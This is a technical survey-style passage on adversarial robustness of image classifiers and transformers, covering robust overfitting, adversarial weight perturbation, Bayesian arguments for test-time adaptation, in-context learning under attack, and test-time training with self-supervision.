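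However, a correct answer has to outscore both rivals at once. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.36. At a budget of 0.4, raising $w_2$ from 0 to $w_1$ increases the chance of beating one given rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both from 66% to 57%. Dropping the shared features therefore helps in this case. The model also assumes training on the full distribution, so overfitting cannot occur in it. The evidence for this explanation is the measurements from real networks, which show a correlation between shared features and robust accuracy.

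### Learning rate, curvature and gradient noise

Each training update uses a random batch of images, so the weights fluctuate around an average path. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) treats the fluctuating weights as a probability distribution and uses PAC-Bayesian theory to bound the expected test loss of weights drawn from it. The bound depends on the training loss and on how far the distribution is from one fixed before seeing the data.

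One term in their bound is $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$. Here $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the adversarial training loss in direction i of weight space, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in that direction. Fluctuations do more harm where the loss curves sharply. Once training has settled at a learning rate η,

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)},$$

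where $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the gradient noise and κ is the momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over into the next. The formula requires $\lambda_i<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, because in sharper directions the updates overshoot and diverge. With κ = 0.9, the highest stable curvature is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01.

In Xu and Zhang's explanation, the high initial learning rate keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions. Just after the first learning-rate cut, the curvature and gradient noise are about the same, but the learning rate is ten times smaller, so the harmful term in the bound shrinks at least tenfold. Another term grows, but only logarithmically, so robust test error drops. Training then moves into sharper regions that the old learning rate ruled out. On an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvatures rose fourfold between epochs 100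 and 150 and the gradient noise doubled. The harmful term grew again, and robust test error rose with it. In ordinary training, by contrast, curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the second cut.

Curvature has less effect in this formula than the explanation suggests, because the weights fluctuate less in sharper directions. If $\lambda_i$ rises from 30 to 120 at a learning rate of 0.01 and the noise doubles, the term grows about 2.7-fold, with a factor of 2 from the noise and only 1.35 from the curvature. Xu and Zhang estimated these terms in at most 20 directions, for a network with millions of weights. Their measurements follow the test error over time, but do not prove that the growing term causes the error to rise.

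### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang proposed adversarial weight perturbation in 2020 as a way to keep curvature low. At each step, PGD first perturbs the images. The method then moves the weights a short distance v in a direction that raises the loss on those images, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. In effect, it minimises

$$\max_{\|v\|\le r}\hat L(w+v),$$

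where $\hat L$ is the adversarial training loss and r limits the size of the weight perturbation. Near a minimum, where the gradient is small, this adds roughly $\tfrac12r^2\lambda_{\max}$ to the loss, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. With r = 0.1, a curvature of 10 adds 0.05 and a curvature of 100 adds 0.5, so training favours flatter regions.

In Xu and Zhang's experiments, the method limited the late growth of curvature and noise and narrowed the train–test gap, but it also left the training loss high. They argue that a network needs sharp curvature in a few directions, those tied to robust features, to reach a low adversarial loss. Too strong a penalty flattens these directions as well, and the network underfits. Xu and Zhang suggest sparing these directions and penalising curvature in the others. Their main experiments do not vary the strength of the penalty, so they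 do not show at what point it becomes too strong.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations are compatible. For instance, hard images could cause the growing gradient noise. But each explanation implies a different way to prevent robust overfitting.

If a low learning rate causes robust overfitting, it should occur even without a sudden cut in the rate. Rice and colleagues lowered the learning rate more smoothly, and robust overfitting still occurred, only more gradually. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, show a run with a constant learning rate of 0.01 that also overfits severely. Both results are consistent with the account of Xu and Zhang, whose limit on curvature depends on the learning rate itself. They are also compatible with the account of Liu and colleagues, since a low learning rate may make hard images easier to fit.

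Changing the images while keeping the training procedure is a better test. The learning rate alone cannot explain why training on the 10,000 easiest images caused no decline in robust test accuracy. If Xu and Zhang are right, curvature and noise should stay low in that run, and if Wei and colleagues are right, the similarities between classes should stay high. If either measurement changed as much as in a normal run while robust test accuracy held steady, that would be evidence against the corresponding explanation.

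Results at larger perturbation budgets might also help decide between the explanations. Liu and colleagues found that robust overfitting gets worse as the budget grows, while Wei and colleagues predict that it weakens above 8/255 because the network learns fewer shared features to begin with. In Wei and colleagues' figures, the drop in robust accuracy does shrink, from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 points at 16/255, but it is nearly constant as a share of the best accuracy (11% at 8/255, 12% at 12/255 and 10% at 16/255). The benefit of soft labels doesn't show which explanation is right either, because Liu and colleagues can also explain it by the network no longer having to fit the hard images so closely.

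### When adversarial training reaches the optimum

Li and Telgarsky proved that adversarial training with early stopping can come arbitrarily close to the best possible adversarial test loss. The result applies to two-class problems with almost any data distribution, including those with noisy labels, and to very general attacks, including ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size.

The network has one hidden layer of m units,

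$$f(W;x)=\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max(0,\,w_j^\top x),$$

where s scales the output and the signs $a_j$ are random and fixed. Training changes only the weights $w_j$, which start at random Gaussian values $W_0$. At each step, an idealised attacker finds the worst perturbation of every training input exactly, and gradient descent updates the weights on the logistic loss. Training stops if the weights move further than 2D from $W_0$, for some chosen distance D, or otherwise after t steps. The final network is the one with the lowest adversarial training loss up to that point.

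The proof compares this network with any reference network Z within distance D of the starting weights. Let $\mathcal L$ be the adversarial test loss, n the number of training inputs, d their dimension, and b the ℓ2 length of the longest perturbation. Provided that ηs² is at most 1, then with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathcal L(W)\le\frac{2}{2-\eta s^2}\,\mathcal L_0(Z)+O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\eta t}+\frac{sD\,(d+\sqrt{bm})}{\sqrt n}+\frac{sD^{4/3}d^{1/3}}{m^{1/6}}\right).$$

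$\mathcal L_0(Z)$ is the loss of Z when the network is approximated as linear in its weights near $W_0$. The first error term comes from stopping after a finite number of steps, and the second from limited data. The third is the error of the linear approximation, which is accurate only if the weights stay near their starting values, and early stopping keeps them there.

A wide enough network of this kind can approximate any continuous function, and Li and Telgarsky proved that continuous functions can come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial loss any function can achieve, so some reference network is nearly optimal. If m grows like √n, t grows like n, and s and η change at suitable rates, the trained network's adversarial loss converges to the optimum as n increases.

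A nearly optimal loss does not by itself guarantee a nearly optimal robust error. Suppose the only inputs are −1 and +1, the labels are random, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. Always giving the same answer is optimal, with a robust error of 50%. A classifier whose score is barely positive at +1 and barely negative at −1 has almost the lowest possible loss, but the attacker can make it wrong every time. Adding a small constant to the score gives both inputs the same label, which brings the robust error back to 50%. Li and Telgarsky proved that with the best such constant, the robust error exceeds the optimum by at most about 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 still allows about 12 percentage points of excess error.

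The assumptions are far from practice. Real attacks such as PGD are not exact, and real networks are deep, distinguish more than two classes and move far from their starting weights. For 50,000 training images, a width of √n is only 224 hidden units, and Rice and colleagues found that wider networks were more robust. The guaranteed convergence is also slow. With the growth rates that Li and Telgarsky chose, the third error term shrinks only like $n^{-1/36}$, so halving it takes about 69 billion times as much data. This is only an upper bound, so the true error may fall much faster. Li and Telgarsky also note that their stopping point probably comes well before robust overfitting begins, so the theorem doesn't explain the overfitting.

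Even so, the theorem rules out the general claim that adversarial training inherently cannot produce an optimal robust classifier. In this setting, a static model trained on enough data can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, and adapting to a single test input could not improve on that optimum. Claims that adversarial training is suboptimal must therefore depend on real conditions that differ from the theorem's idealised ones, such as the attack, the network or the unlimited data. The argument that an optimal predictor must adapt at test time concerns limited data.

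## Whether the optimal robust predictor must adapt at test time

*Test-time Adaptation for Better Adversarial Robustness*, submitted to ICLR 2023, argues that adversarial training does not necessarily come close to the best possible performance on new inputs. Its abstract claims that, under suitable assumptions, the Bayesian optimal robust estimator requires test-time adaptation. The paper builds on a 2021 method by Huang, Liu, Salzmann, Süsstrunk and Zhang that fine-tunes a network on each test input. Huang (2021) justified the method with experiments when presenting it in a seminar, so the Bayesian claim would add a theoretical reason for it to work. The abstract does not state the assumptions, but the definition of a Bayesian optimum is enough to work out when such a claim can be true.

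A Bayesian optimum is a less demanding standard than the robust Bayes error, which assumes that the data distribution is fully known. A Bayesian learner has only a training set and beliefs about which distributions are plausible. The Bayesian optimal predictor has the lowest expected error given those beliefs.

### Averaging over the possible distributions

The learner starts with a prior probability for every distribution that the data might have, and uses the training set to revise these into posterior probabilities. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the distribution, such as the class means, and S for the training set. The posterior predictive is

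$$p(y\mid x,S)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x,S)\,d\theta,\qquad p(\theta\mid x,S)\propto p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid S).$$

This is the probability of label y for input x, averaged over all values of θ. The average gives more weight to values of θ under which x is more likely, so the weights depend on the test input. If the prior is right and nobody attacks the input, choosing the most probable label under this average gives the lowest expected error.

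The average may not match any single θ. Suppose two classes are equally common, and inputs are Gaussian around m in the positive class and around −m in the negative class, with variance 1 in every direction. After training, the learner gives a probability of 0.8 to m = (2, 0) and 0.2 to m = (0, 2). If the learner knew m, the optimal boundary would be a line through the origin, vertical for (2, 0) and horizontal for (0, 2). Averaging the densities over both values of m and setting the two classes equal gives the boundary

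$$0.8\,\sinh(2x_1)+0.2\,\sinh(2x_2)=0,$$

where sinh(t) is $(e^t-e^{-t})/2$. This boundary passes near (−0.1, 0.37) and (−1, 1.68). A line from the origin to (−0.1, 0.37) has a slope of −3.7, and one from the origin to (−1, 1.68) has a slope of about −1.7. The optimal boundary is therefore a curve, and no single line through the origin fits it.

The boundary bends because the test input contains information about m. For example, inputs near (0, 2) are common if m is the second mean and rare if it is the first. Observing an unlabeled input at (0, 2) therefore raises the probability that m = (0, 2) from 20% to 87%. The table gives the expected error of four rules when there is no attack.

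| Rule | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Optimal line if m is known | 2.3% |
| Posterior predictive | 6.3% |
| Best single line | 6.5% |
| Average with the weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 | 10.9% |

Uncertainty about m lowers accuracy by at least 4 points, and restricting the classifier to a single line lowers it by only about 0.2 more. The rule with fixed weights averages the label probabilities for the two means but ignores what the test input reveals about m. It almost always follows the sign of $x_1$, so it does little better than guessing when m is (0, 2). Averaging over parameters is therefore not enough to reach the Bayesian optimum if the model also describes how the inputs are distributed.

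### Adaptation to one input is a fixed function

One can also write the curved boundary as a linear rule whose weights change with the input. For each x, take the weights

$$w(x)=\left(\frac{0.8\,\sinh(2x_1)}{x_1},\ \frac{0.2\,\sinh(2x_2)}{x_2}\right)$$

and return the sign of $w(x)^\top x$. (If a coordinate is zero, sinh(2x)/x takes its limiting value of 2.) The score $w(x)^\top x$ equals the left side of the boundary equation, so this rule always returns the optimal label. Near (−0.1, 0.37) the weight on $x_1$ is 3.7 times the weight on $x_2$, and near (−1, 1.68) it is 1.7 times.

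A linear classifier must therefore adapt to each input to reach the optimum. But a static classifier that computes the two sinh terms directly gives the same labels as the adaptive linear one.

Any deterministic method that computes new weights A(x) from a single test input x is a fixed function of that input, $F(x)=f_{A(x)}(x)$. If F is reasonably regular, a large enough static network could approximate it. F is a fixed function even when the method fine-tunes on a self-supervised task, because the labels for that task come from x itself. If the adaptation is random, each x gets a fixed probability distribution over labels instead of a single label.

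An attack does not change this conclusion either. Let $R_\varepsilon(f;\theta)$ be the robust error of a classifier f when the data distribution is the one given by θ. Averaging over the posterior gives

$$\int R_\varepsilon(f;\theta)\,p(\theta\mid S)\,d\theta=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y\mid S)}\big(f(x+\delta)\ne y\ \text{ for some }\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big),$$

where $p(x,y\mid S)$ is the distribution of a new labelled input given the training set. The equality holds because robust error is a probability, and one can average a probability over θ before or after drawing the input. The Bayesian optimal robust predictor is thus the best robust classifier for $p(x,y\mid S)$. It depends on the training set, but once training is over it is a fixed function of the input.

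Sometimes this function is even linear. Suppose the posterior for the class mean is Gaussian with mean m and covariance V, and the noise has covariance Σ. New inputs are then Gaussian around m or −m with covariance Σ + V. Under an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than the length of m, the formula for the best robust classifier for Gaussian data gives the weights

$$w=(\Sigma+V+\tau I)^{-1}m,\qquad \tau\|w\|=\varepsilon.$$

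A test input still changes the learner's beliefs about the class mean, but the same line gives the optimal label for every input. A Gaussian posterior with the same mean and covariance as the two-point example, for instance, has m = (1.6, 0.4), and its optimal direction without an attack is about (1.26, 0.74). The curve in the two-point example therefore comes from having two separate candidates for the mean, not from the amount of uncertainty.

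The optimal estimator can therefore require adaptation in two cases: when it must pick one member of a limited model class, such as one line, or when the predictor receives information at test time beyond the single input.

### How much a limited model class can lose

The loss from using one linear rule was tiny in the two-dimensional example, but it can be very large. Suppose inputs have 100 features, each with noise of variance 1. The class mean is 6 in one feature and 0 in the other 99, and the training data don't show which feature it is. The best fixed linear rule weights all features equally and has a clean error of 27%. An adaptive rule can instead pick the feature with the largest absolute value in the test input and return its sign. Its clean error is about 0.1%, because noise rarely produces a value near 6.

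The difference is even larger under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, where no fixed linear rule does much better than guessing. The attacker can fool the adaptive rule only by making a feature with the wrong sign larger than the informative one, which is possible for less than 6% of inputs. A static network with enough hidden units could also find the largest feature, but it would have to learn to do so.

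This is the best case for adaptation. A network's architecture and training method may make some functions hard to learn, and a few steps of computation at test time might produce them more easily. However, the adaptive weights in these examples work because they use the structure of the problem. A self-supervised task, such as predicting how an image was rotated, is not similarly guaranteed to move the weights towards the posterior predictive, so whether it does must be tested experimentally.

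Adaptation can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the two-dimensional example, the optimal rule labels the input (−0.5, 2) as positive. Freezing the weights adapted to this input gives a straight boundary 1.36 away. The actual boundary is curved and only 0.58 away, because the weights change as the attacker moves the input. An evaluation with frozen weights would therefore wrongly count this input as robust at a budget of 1.

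Additional information at test time can lower the error below what any static predictor can achieve. In the two-dimensional example, enough unlabelled test inputs would show which mean is right and lower the error from 6.3% to about 2.3%. A static predictor cannot use this information, however large the network, because it processes each input separately.

### Posteriors based on worst-case loss

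Researchers have designed Bayesian predictors for attacked inputs. The posterior in these predictors often differs from the ordinary one because it gives more weight to parameters that fit the training data under attack.

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, worked this out for models that predict a number y as $\theta^\top x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². An ordinary posterior depends on the squared errors $(y-\theta^\top x)^2$. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget δ can move the prediction by up to $\delta\|\theta\|$, and does the most harm by moving it further from y. Up to a constant, the worst-case loss is therefore

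$$\ell_\delta(\theta,x,y)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(|y-\theta^\top x|+\delta\|\theta\|\big)^2 .$$

For example, if the error is 0.5, the length of θ is 2 and δ is 0.1, the attacker raises the error to 0.7 and the squared error from 0.25 to 0.49. The attack raises the squared error more when θ is long, particularly on training inputs that the model already fits badly.

With a prior π(θ), the robust posterior is

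$$q_\delta(\theta)\propto\pi(\theta)\exp\Big(-\sum_i\ell_\delta(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big).$$

When δ is zero, q is the ordinary posterior. When δ is above zero, q is a Gibbs posterior, meaning that a chosen loss replaces the negative log-likelihood in Bayes' rule. It represents a preference for robust parameters and is not strictly a belief about which parameters generated the data. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that other definitions of a robust posterior are possible.

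They derived PAC-Bayesian bounds on the expected loss of both posteriors, on clean and attacked inputs. The bounds hold even when the attack budget at test time differs from the one in training. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, the robust posterior withstood attacks better than the ordinary one.

This predictor does not need to adapt. Averaging $\theta^\top x$ over the robust posterior gives $\bar\theta^\top x$, where $\bar\theta$ is the average parameter vector. The average prediction is therefore a linear function with the same weights for every test input.

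### Uncertainty about the attack

A worst-case loss assumes that the attacker always finds the most harmful perturbation. In *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) instead describe the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, which gives the chance that a clean input x becomes the attacked input x′. This distribution, which they call an adversarial channel, depends on θ because an attacker who knows the model can choose perturbations that harm it. In their notation, θ determines only the labels, and a separate parameter φ determines the distribution of clean inputs.

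Their reactive defence trains on clean data and handles the attack at test time. It assumes that the true label depends on the clean input x, which nobody observes, and computes

$$p(y\mid x',S)=\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,\varphi)\mid x',S}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\mid x',\theta,\varphi}\big[p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]\Big].$$

The inner average runs over the clean inputs that the attacker could have started from. The outer average runs over the parameters, with more weight on those that make x′ likely. Arce and colleagues conclude that the exact calculation involves Bayesian updates of both the clean input and the parameters at test time, even for a single test input.

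Suppose two parameter values are equally probable after training. The first gives the observed input a likelihood of 0.02 and puts the probability of "cat" at 30%, while the second gives it 0.06 and puts "cat" at 90%. Ignoring the likelihoods gives an average probability of 60% for "cat". Using them to update the probabilities of the parameter values gives the second value three times as much weight as the first and raises the average to 75%.

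This parameter update arises differently from the one in the two-mean example. There, the unknown mean determined both where inputs lie and how to label them. In this framework, x′ contains information about θ only because the attack depends on θ. If the channel just added random noise, the update would leave beliefs about θ unchanged.

Both updates follow fixed formulas, so the reactive defence is again a fixed function of x′ once the training data and the channel are given. Adaptation is still a natural way to compute it, because working out the function for every possible x′ in advance would be impractical. Even the test-time computation is often too difficult, because it requires a model of clean inputs and the channel's probability density, which is usually unavailable if the attack is an iterative search such as PGD. Arce and colleagues used the stored training inputs to approximate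 the distribution of clean inputs, and tested versions with and without the parameter update.

Their proactive defence moves the work into training. It replaces the probability of each training label with its average over attacks on that image, which gives the robust posterior

$$p_R(\theta\mid S)\propto p(\theta)\prod_i\mathbb{E}_{x_i'\mid x_i,\theta}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\big].$$

At test time, it averages the predictions for x′ over this posterior. Adversarial training is the special case in which the attack is always the worst one, the prior is flat, and the most probable θ replaces the average. Keeping the worst-case attack but averaging over θ gives the posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues.

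The proactive defence avoids test-time updates only by assuming, in its final step, that seeing x′ does not change the posterior for θ. This is an approximation, because the channel implies that seeing x′ could change it.

Arce and colleagues compared these defences on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, using small Bayesian networks that approximate the posterior over their weights.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
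|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian network | 96% | 6% |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 87% | 14% |
| Proactive, one-step attack plus noise | 96% | 67% |
| Proactive, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Proactive, attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% |
| Reactive, without the parameter update | 87% | 77% |
| Reactive, with the parameter update | 89% | 81% |

The fall from 96% to 6% shows that averaging over weights gives little protection by itself. The 14% for adversarial training is a weak baseline, because training with a one-step attack often fails against attacks with many steps. This baseline and the proactive method with one noisy attack both mix clean and attacked images equally and differ mainly in the noise, so the 53-point gap between them measures the benefit of random attacks in training. The experiment does not show how the Bayesian methods compare with multi-step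 adversarial training.

The results also vary a lot. In a separate test of the mixture method, drawing 50 attacks per training image instead of one raised robust accuracy from 67% to 83%, but the standard deviations were 27 and 14 points.

The comparison between the two reactive versions is the most relevant to adaptation. The parameter update raised robust accuracy by 4 points, with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points. Its effect on confidence was clearer. The average negative log-likelihood, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was 4.1 with the update and 10.7 without it. However, these tests used PGD and its variants, so the 81% is an upper bound, and an attack designed around the reactive steps might lower it.

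In regression, both proactive and reactive defences limited the damage. On a dataset of wine-quality ratings, the strongest attack raised the ordinary network's typical error from 0.75 to 22.5. When the network was trained on attacks from a second network, its error rose only from 0.79 to 0.96. The reactive method with the parameter update had an error of about 1.1 with or without the attack, so it was more stable but less accurate on clean inputs.

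### Learning a new task from clean examples

The case for adaptation is strongest when the predictor receives labelled examples at test time. Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. Kumano asked whether a transformer adversarially trained on many tasks can be robust on a new one after seeing only N clean labelled examples, called demonstrations.

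Each task has two equally common classes, and its inputs have the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where y is +1 or −1 and U is a random rotation or reflection of the d-dimensional space. The mean μ and the covariance Σ are the same for all tasks, but U is new for each task. The attacker may alter the input that needs a label, called the query, by an ℓ2 distance smaller than the length of μ. The attacker cannot alter the demonstrations.

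For a known U, the optimal robust direction is the Gaussian solution multiplied by U, $U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$. Without demonstrations, no predictor can do better than guessing, because U and −U are equally likely and replacing one with the other swaps the classes, so a query alone contains no information about its label. Any predictor here must therefore adapt to the demonstrations to beat guessing, however expressive its model class.

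#### How the layers compute the optimal direction

Kumano's theory covers linear transformers, which leave out the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to weight their inputs. In his construction, every input has a score, which starts at the label for a demonstration and at zero for the query. Each layer multiplies every demonstration input by its score, averages the results into a vector v, and adds $\xi\,v^\top x$ to the score of every input x, where ξ is a trained number. The query's score after the last layer determines its predicted label.

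With unlimited demonstrations, the first layer's average is Uμ, so a single layer can only produce the direction of μ. A second layer uses the updated scores and adds a multiple of Σμ. After L layers, the reachable directions are combinations of $\mu,\Sigma\mu,\dots,\Sigma^{L-1}\mu$.

The earlier two-dimensional example with Σ = diag(1, 0.25), μ = (1.5, 0.8) and a budget of 0.5 shows why depth helps. One layer gives the direction (1.5, 0.8), which has a robust error of 9.4%. The optimal direction is

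$$(1.2,\,1.6)=2.4\,\mu-1.6\,\Sigma\mu,$$

and its robust error is 7.5%. Two layers with ξ equal to 1 and about −0.19 produce this combination up to a positive factor.

In general, if μ has nonzero components in the eigenspaces of exactly r distinct eigenvalues of Σ, the optimal direction is a combination of the first r vectors in the sequence, so r layers are enough. Fewer layers can also perform well.

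#### What pretraining achieves

Kumano proved that for L at least r, some fixed set of weights brings the robust error on any task to within a constant times 1/N of the robust Bayes error, with high probability. Training also has to find such weights. If one minimises the worst-case loss exactly over T pretraining tasks, with a limit on the size of the weights, the bound becomes

$$\text{excess robust error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N .$$

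The first term reflects what the transformer learns about the structure that tasks share, and the second reflects what it learns about the new task from the demonstrations. The bound reaches zero only if both T and N grow.

Ordinary pretraining falls short of the robust optimum even with unlimited data, because it trains the transformer to compute the clean-optimal direction $U\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. This direction differs from the robust one whenever there is an attack and r is at least 2. In the two-dimensional example, the transformer would have a robust error of 8.3% instead of 7.5%. Demonstrations alone are therefore not enough, because the transformer must also learn during pretraining how to use them against an attack.

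Gradient descent may not find the exact minimum that the main theorem assumes. Kumano proved that an idealised, continuous version of gradient descent reaches the robust optimum, but only for two layers, r of at most 2, and training limited to one matrix in the final layer.

Robust prediction also needs more demonstrations than clean prediction. To come equally close to their respective optima, clean prediction needs only one demonstration, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of features. Going from 100 to 10,000 features therefore increases the number tenfold. Schmidt and colleagues found the same sample requirement for training a single classifier, so adversarial pretraining does not remove it. The √d requirement is consistent with the 1/N rate because the constant in that rate may depend on d.

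#### Experiments and limits

In simulations with 100 features and r = 10, Kumano trained transformers on 40,000 tasks with 100,000 demonstrations each. An adversarially trained transformer with ten layers almost reached the robust Bayes error, and even one with two layers came close. The error of a ten-layer transformer with ordinary training stayed far above it.

He also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to separate pairs of image classes, and tested them on classes not seen in training. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, from 27.6% to 52.8%, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, another photograph collection, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. The Tiny ImageNet result is barely above the 50% robust accuracy that a model would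 get on these two-class tasks by always giving the same answer, if the classes are equally common.

The guarantee depends heavily on all tasks sharing μ and Σ, so that a new task differs from the pretraining tasks only in its orientation. Kumano leaves non-Gaussian data and tasks with their own means or covariances to future work. He used generative AI for critical steps in the proofs and states that he checked them all independently.

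The assumption that the demonstrations are clean is equally important. Kumano cites earlier work in which an attacker who altered the demonstrations could make a transformer give any output for an unmodified query. If an attacker can manipulate the extra information that a predictor learns from at test time, that information becomes another target.

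## Fine-tuning the network on each test input

Fine-tuning a network on a test input requires a loss that does not depend on the input's unknown label. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses rotation prediction for this. The method rotates the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle, which is known for any image because the method applied the rotation.

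### The test-time training algorithm

The network has one set of lower layers, the shared feature extractor, and two heads on top of it. One head predicts the class and the other predicts the rotation. Write $\theta_e$ for the weights of the extractor, $\theta_m$ for those of the classification head and $\theta_s$ for those of the rotation head. Before deployment, ordinary training minimises the sum of the classification loss $l_m$ and the rotation loss $l_s$ over the labelled images:

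$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[l_m(x_i,y_i;\theta_e,\theta_m)+l_s(x_i;\theta_e,\theta_s)\Big].$$

When a test image x arrives, the method does the following:

1. It makes a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of x.
2. It computes the rotation loss on the batch and moves the extractor's weights one gradient step downhill. It repeats both steps ten times, with a learning rate of 0.001.
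3. It classifies x with the updated extractor and the unchanged classification head.
4. It restores the original weights before the next image.

An online version takes only one gradient step per image but keeps the updated weights, so information about the test distribution accumulates.

Sun and colleagues designed the method for natural changes such as noise, blur and fog, and did not test it against attacks. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, training on both tasks lowered the error from 8.9% to 8.1%, and adaptation lowered it by another 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of 2,000 images collected the same way as the original, the error fell from 17.4% to 16.7% with training on both tasks and to 15.9% with adaptation. The gains were much larger on heavily corrupted images, especially for the online version.

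The auxiliary task also has to suit the image. Adaptation did not help on video frames of aeroplanes. Most of those frames had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation, and an aeroplane in an empty sky can look plausible at any angle.

### When a step on the auxiliary loss helps

Let $g_m$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the extractor's weights. For a small learning rate η, one step on the auxiliary loss changes the classification loss to

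$$l_m(\theta_e-\eta g_s)\;\approx\; l_m(\theta_e)-\eta\,g_m^\top g_s .$$

The classification loss therefore falls if $g_m^\top g_s$ is positive, meaning that the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If $g_m$ changes by at most β per unit of movement in the weights, the approximation is off by at most $\tfrac12\beta\eta^2\|g_s\|^2$. If, in addition, $g_m^\top g_s$ is at least c and neither gradient is longer than G, a learning rate of $c/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the classification loss by at least $c^2/(2\beta G^2)$. Sun and colleagues state their theorem for convex losses, but the limit β is enough for this argument.

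The loss of a real network has kinks and may not satisfy even that condition, so Sun and colleagues also measured the alignment. They used 75 test sets, made from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The average of $g_m^\top g_s$ over a test set correlated with the improvement from adaptation at 0.93, and at 0.89 for the online version. This is strong evidence for the explanation on natural corruptions. It is less informative about single images, and the alignment can't be used as a safety check at test time because $g_m$ depends on the label that the network is supposed to predict.

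### How an attacker can reverse the effect

The alignment depends on the input, and the attacker chooses the input. A simplified model from Sun and colleagues makes the problem visible. Both tasks predict a number from shared features Ax, the main task as $v^\top Ax$ and the auxiliary task as $w^\top Ax$, and each loss is half the squared error. If $e_m$ and $e_s$ are the two errors (target minus prediction), then

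$$g_m^\top g_s=e_m\,e_s\,(v^\top w)\,\|x\|^2 ,$$

and an auxiliary step changes the main prediction by $\eta\,e_s\,(v^\top w)\|x\|^2$.

Suppose A is the identity, v = (1, 0), w = (1, 1) and η = 1, with a main target of 2 and an auxiliary target of 1.5. For the input (1, 0), both predictions are 1. The auxiliary step raises the main prediction to 1.5 and cuts the main loss from 0.5 to 0.125. If an attacker changes the input to (1, 1), the main prediction before adaptation is still 1, because it ignores the second feature. But the auxiliary prediction rises to 2, which is above its target, so the adaptation step lowers the main prediction to 0. This raises the main loss to 2, so the perturbation does harm only because the model adapts.

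An attack that treats the weights as constants would not find this perturbation. At the input (1, 0), the gradient of the main prediction with respect to the second feature is zero for the original weights. It is also zero for the adapted weights if one freezes them. The real gradient is −1, and it comes entirely from the way the weights respond to the input. For one adaptation step, the full gradient is

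$$\frac{d}{dx}\,l_m\big(x,y;\theta_e(x)\big)=\nabla_x l_m-\eta\left(\frac{\partial g_s}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_e}l_m ,$$

with both gradients of $l_m$ taken at the adapted weights. The second term is what a frozen-weight attack leaves out. With ten steps the attacker has to differentiate through all ten, and if the crops are random, average over many draws. This is expensive but involves no new principle.

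A small learning rate limits both the damage and the benefit, since one step can change the classification loss by only about ηG² in either direction.

### Meta adversarial training

Joint training does nothing directly to align the two gradients. The method that Huang presented in 2021, for which the later Bayesian argument supplied a theoretical motive, addresses this by putting the fine-tuning step inside adversarial training. The training then looks for weights that are good after adaptation, even if they are not the best before it. With a single adaptation step of size α, a two-level objective of this kind is

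$$\min_{\theta_e,\theta_m,\theta_s}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;l_m\big(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta_e'(x_i+\delta_i),\,\theta_m\big),$$

$$\text{where}\quad\theta_e'(x)=\theta_e-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_e}l_s(x;\theta_e,\theta_s).$$

The lower level adapts the extractor without the label. The upper level evaluates the adapted network against the label and adjusts the starting weights accordingly.

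By the approximation above, the upper level roughly minimises $l_m-\alpha\,g_m^\top g_s$ on attacked images, so it favours a high alignment $g_m^\top g_s$ as well as a low loss $l_m$. For example, suppose α is 0.1, and one set of starting weights has a loss of 0.60 and an alignment of 0.2, while another has a loss of 0.62 and an alignment of 1. Ordinary adversarial training favours the first set because its loss is lower before adaptation. Adaptation reduces the losses to about 0.58 and 0.52, so meta adversarial training favours the second. Huang likewise motivates the method by saying that it strengthens the correlation between the self-supervised task and classification.

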